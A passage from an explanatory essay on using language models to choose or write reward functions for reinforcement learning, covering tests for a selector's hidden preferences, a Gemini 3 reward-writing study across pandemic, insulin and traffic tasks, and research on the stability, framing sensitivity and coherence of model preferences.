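A designer who already has people's verdicts can check whether the selector's errors consistently favour a particular quality. The designer names the quality in advance, such as smooth movement or a benefit to younger mothers, and looks at the pairs on which the selector and the people disagree. If the errors were pure noise, the selector's choice would have more of that quality about half the time. In the illustration, where taste is the only source of error, the selector's choice would have more of it every time. Suppose the selector favours the smoother policy in 35 of 50 disagreements. The Wilson interval runs from 56% to 81%, which suggests a preference for smoothness,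 provided that the pairs don't share candidates. This test finds only preferences that somebody thought to look for. The designer should also check that the bias isn't in the people's verdicts instead.

The last check is to have another model or a person audit the choices. Another model costs little to run but may share the first one's preferences, since many models are trained on similar text. People, especially the designers, are better auditors here because they can recognise a result they didn't intend even if every model rates it highly.

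### One environment, two objectives

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) ran a larger test of whether the brief overrides the model's assumptions. They used three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Each task had two different true objectives, so no single default could suit both equally well.

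Gemini 3 wrote reward functions for each objective from three kinds of prompt. One described only the task and the data available. Another added a realistic brief, of the kind a careful person might write. The third instead added a very detailed brief, which another model had written after reading the true reward function. The researchers then ranked 500 recorded runs by each reward function and compared the ranking with the true one, using the trajectory alignment coefficient. The averages with a brief were:

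| Task and true objective | Realistic brief | Detailed brief |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: health, freedom and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Pandemic: the same, plus a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| Insulin: treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: health risk and insulin use | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.27 | 0.17 |

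The insulin task gives the clearest sign that a brief can override the model's default. The model's reward functions had a coefficient of −0.20 with the cost objective without a brief, and 0.79 with the realistic brief. The model evidently made treatment cost the goal only when told to.

The traffic results look more like a default preference that persisted despite the brief. With no brief, the coefficient with the speed objective was already 0.67. When the brief also asked for safe distances and smooth driving, the model's reward functions matched the true objective poorly, even with the detailed description. The model may have kept giving too much weight to speed, or the second objective may be much harder to write as code, since it includes thresholds for distance and acceleration and drops to zero after a collision. Comparing those reward functions with the speed objective would help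 distinguish these explanations, because a persistent preference for speed should produce a high coefficient.

The pandemic result also raises doubts about the true objective. In the version with the extra penalty, the agent loses 10 points for tightening the rules by one stage when nobody is infected, and the same number for having the entire population critically ill for one time step. Under the realistic brief, the agent should resist tightening when infections are low, but its primary goal is to prevent severe illness. A public health official who read that brief would probably not guess the true weights either, and might object to them.

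Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried another method, EARS, with the same briefs. Gemini 3 first chooses a short list of measurable features, then compares pairs of imagined outcomes that differ in only one or two of them, and a program fits weights to its choices. For the health objective in the insulin task, the coefficient rose from 0.27 to 0.85 with the realistic brief and from 0.21 to 0.84 with the detailed one. Given the same brief, the model could therefore express the objective much better by comparing outcomes than by writing a formula, so much of the earlier failure must have come from turning the brief into code rather than from a preference for something else.

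The method didn't work for the second traffic objective, where the coefficients were −0.03 and 0.20. The features the model chose may have been unable to express that objective, or its comparisons may have favoured speed. All these figures are averages of only three runs, and some vary widely, so the smaller differences mean little.

### Do models have stable preferences?

A default preference can steer a search only if the model holds it consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found considerable consistency in seven recent models. The researchers asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, then fitted one ranking for each model and topic. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work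 by Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that larger models had more coherent preferences and that different companies' models were converging on similar ones.

Trhlik and colleagues doubt that these preferences belong to the model alone. They had five models make more than 1.2 million choices, either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. These rates matter when a selector weighs one group's benefit against another's, so a designer who embeds the selection prompt in a different task could change the balance without meaning to.

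In comparisons of countries on subjective qualities, all five models shifted towards poorer countries when writing a video script and towards richer ones when they had no writing task. This weakens the case for using a second model as an auditor, since the same wording can push both models the same way. It also means that a prompt with no context isn't neutral, so in the no-brief test the designer should delete only the goal and leave the rest of the prompt as it is.

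The wording of the question can have a far larger effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interests against the group's. The models chose a given option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, using eight framings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points across the framings, while others barely changed. The same framing could also push different model families in opposite directions.

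Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, raise a different objection, that a model's preferences may be incoherent. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. They counted how often a model's preference for the statement never fell as the statement improved. For GPT-5.4, this was true in only 41.3% of the comparisons with reasoning off and 58.6% with reasoning on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3% respectively.

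The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But the theoretical guarantee for the Decision-Language Model assumes something similar, that the selector never gives a lower rating to a candidate that is closer to the goal on every weight. That assumption is doubtful if a model can reject an improved version of a candidate it just preferred.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model's choices can be predictable under one prompt and change under another. An automated search typically uses one prompt template throughout, so consistency within that template is enough to push every round in the same direction. The instability across prompts mainly affects testing, because a designer can't assume that the preferences reported in a published study apply to their own prompt. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026)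 reports a similar result for whether models accept an option that the prompt presents as the default. Their choices depended more on whether the wording sounded like permission or an instruction than on which model was choosing. The paper recommends testing the prompt and the model together.

### One model, many designers

People who choose reward functions have preferences too. Kim and colleagues list subjectivity, inconsistent behaviour and changes over time as sources of error in human judgements, and argue that more data won't remove them. Kwon and colleagues' ten users also wanted different styles of negotiating agent. Four chose styles such as polite or considerate, four chose ones such as stubborn or competitive, and two wanted a versatile negotiator.

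This objection has little force if the designer is the one choosing, because a designer's preference for a polite negotiator is part of the intended objective, even if the brief doesn't mention politeness. It has more force against hired raters, whose preferences have no more claim to decide the matter than a model's. For a single project, a designer choosing between a rater and a model should ask whose preferences are closer to their own.

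The difference between using one model and hiring different people appears across many projects. If 100 designers each choose among five candidates using a selector with the taste in the illustration, the chosen policies will have, on average, 0.82 standard deviations more of the quality the selector favors. If each designer instead hires a different person, with preferences as strong as the model's but equally likely to be for or against the quality, each project will still reflect one person's taste, but the average over all 100 will usually fall within a quarter of a standard deviation of zero.

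People's tastes don't cancel out completely. Raters from one country or one contractor may share many assumptions, and a hundred designers who use the same hastily written metric would all make the same mistake. But designers who use the same model share its default preferences to the extent that their prompts are similar, and an update to the model can change those preferences for all of them at once.

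One advantage of a shared selector is that it is easier to examine than a person. Researchers can run it thousands of times with the brief removed or reversed, whereas a person would get tired and remember earlier answers. If the tests find a bias, everyone who uses that prompt and model can correct for it in their briefs. Individual designers are unlikely to discover the bias from a single project, where a shift of 0.82 standard deviations can easily be mistaken for chance. They would need to compare choices from many projects.
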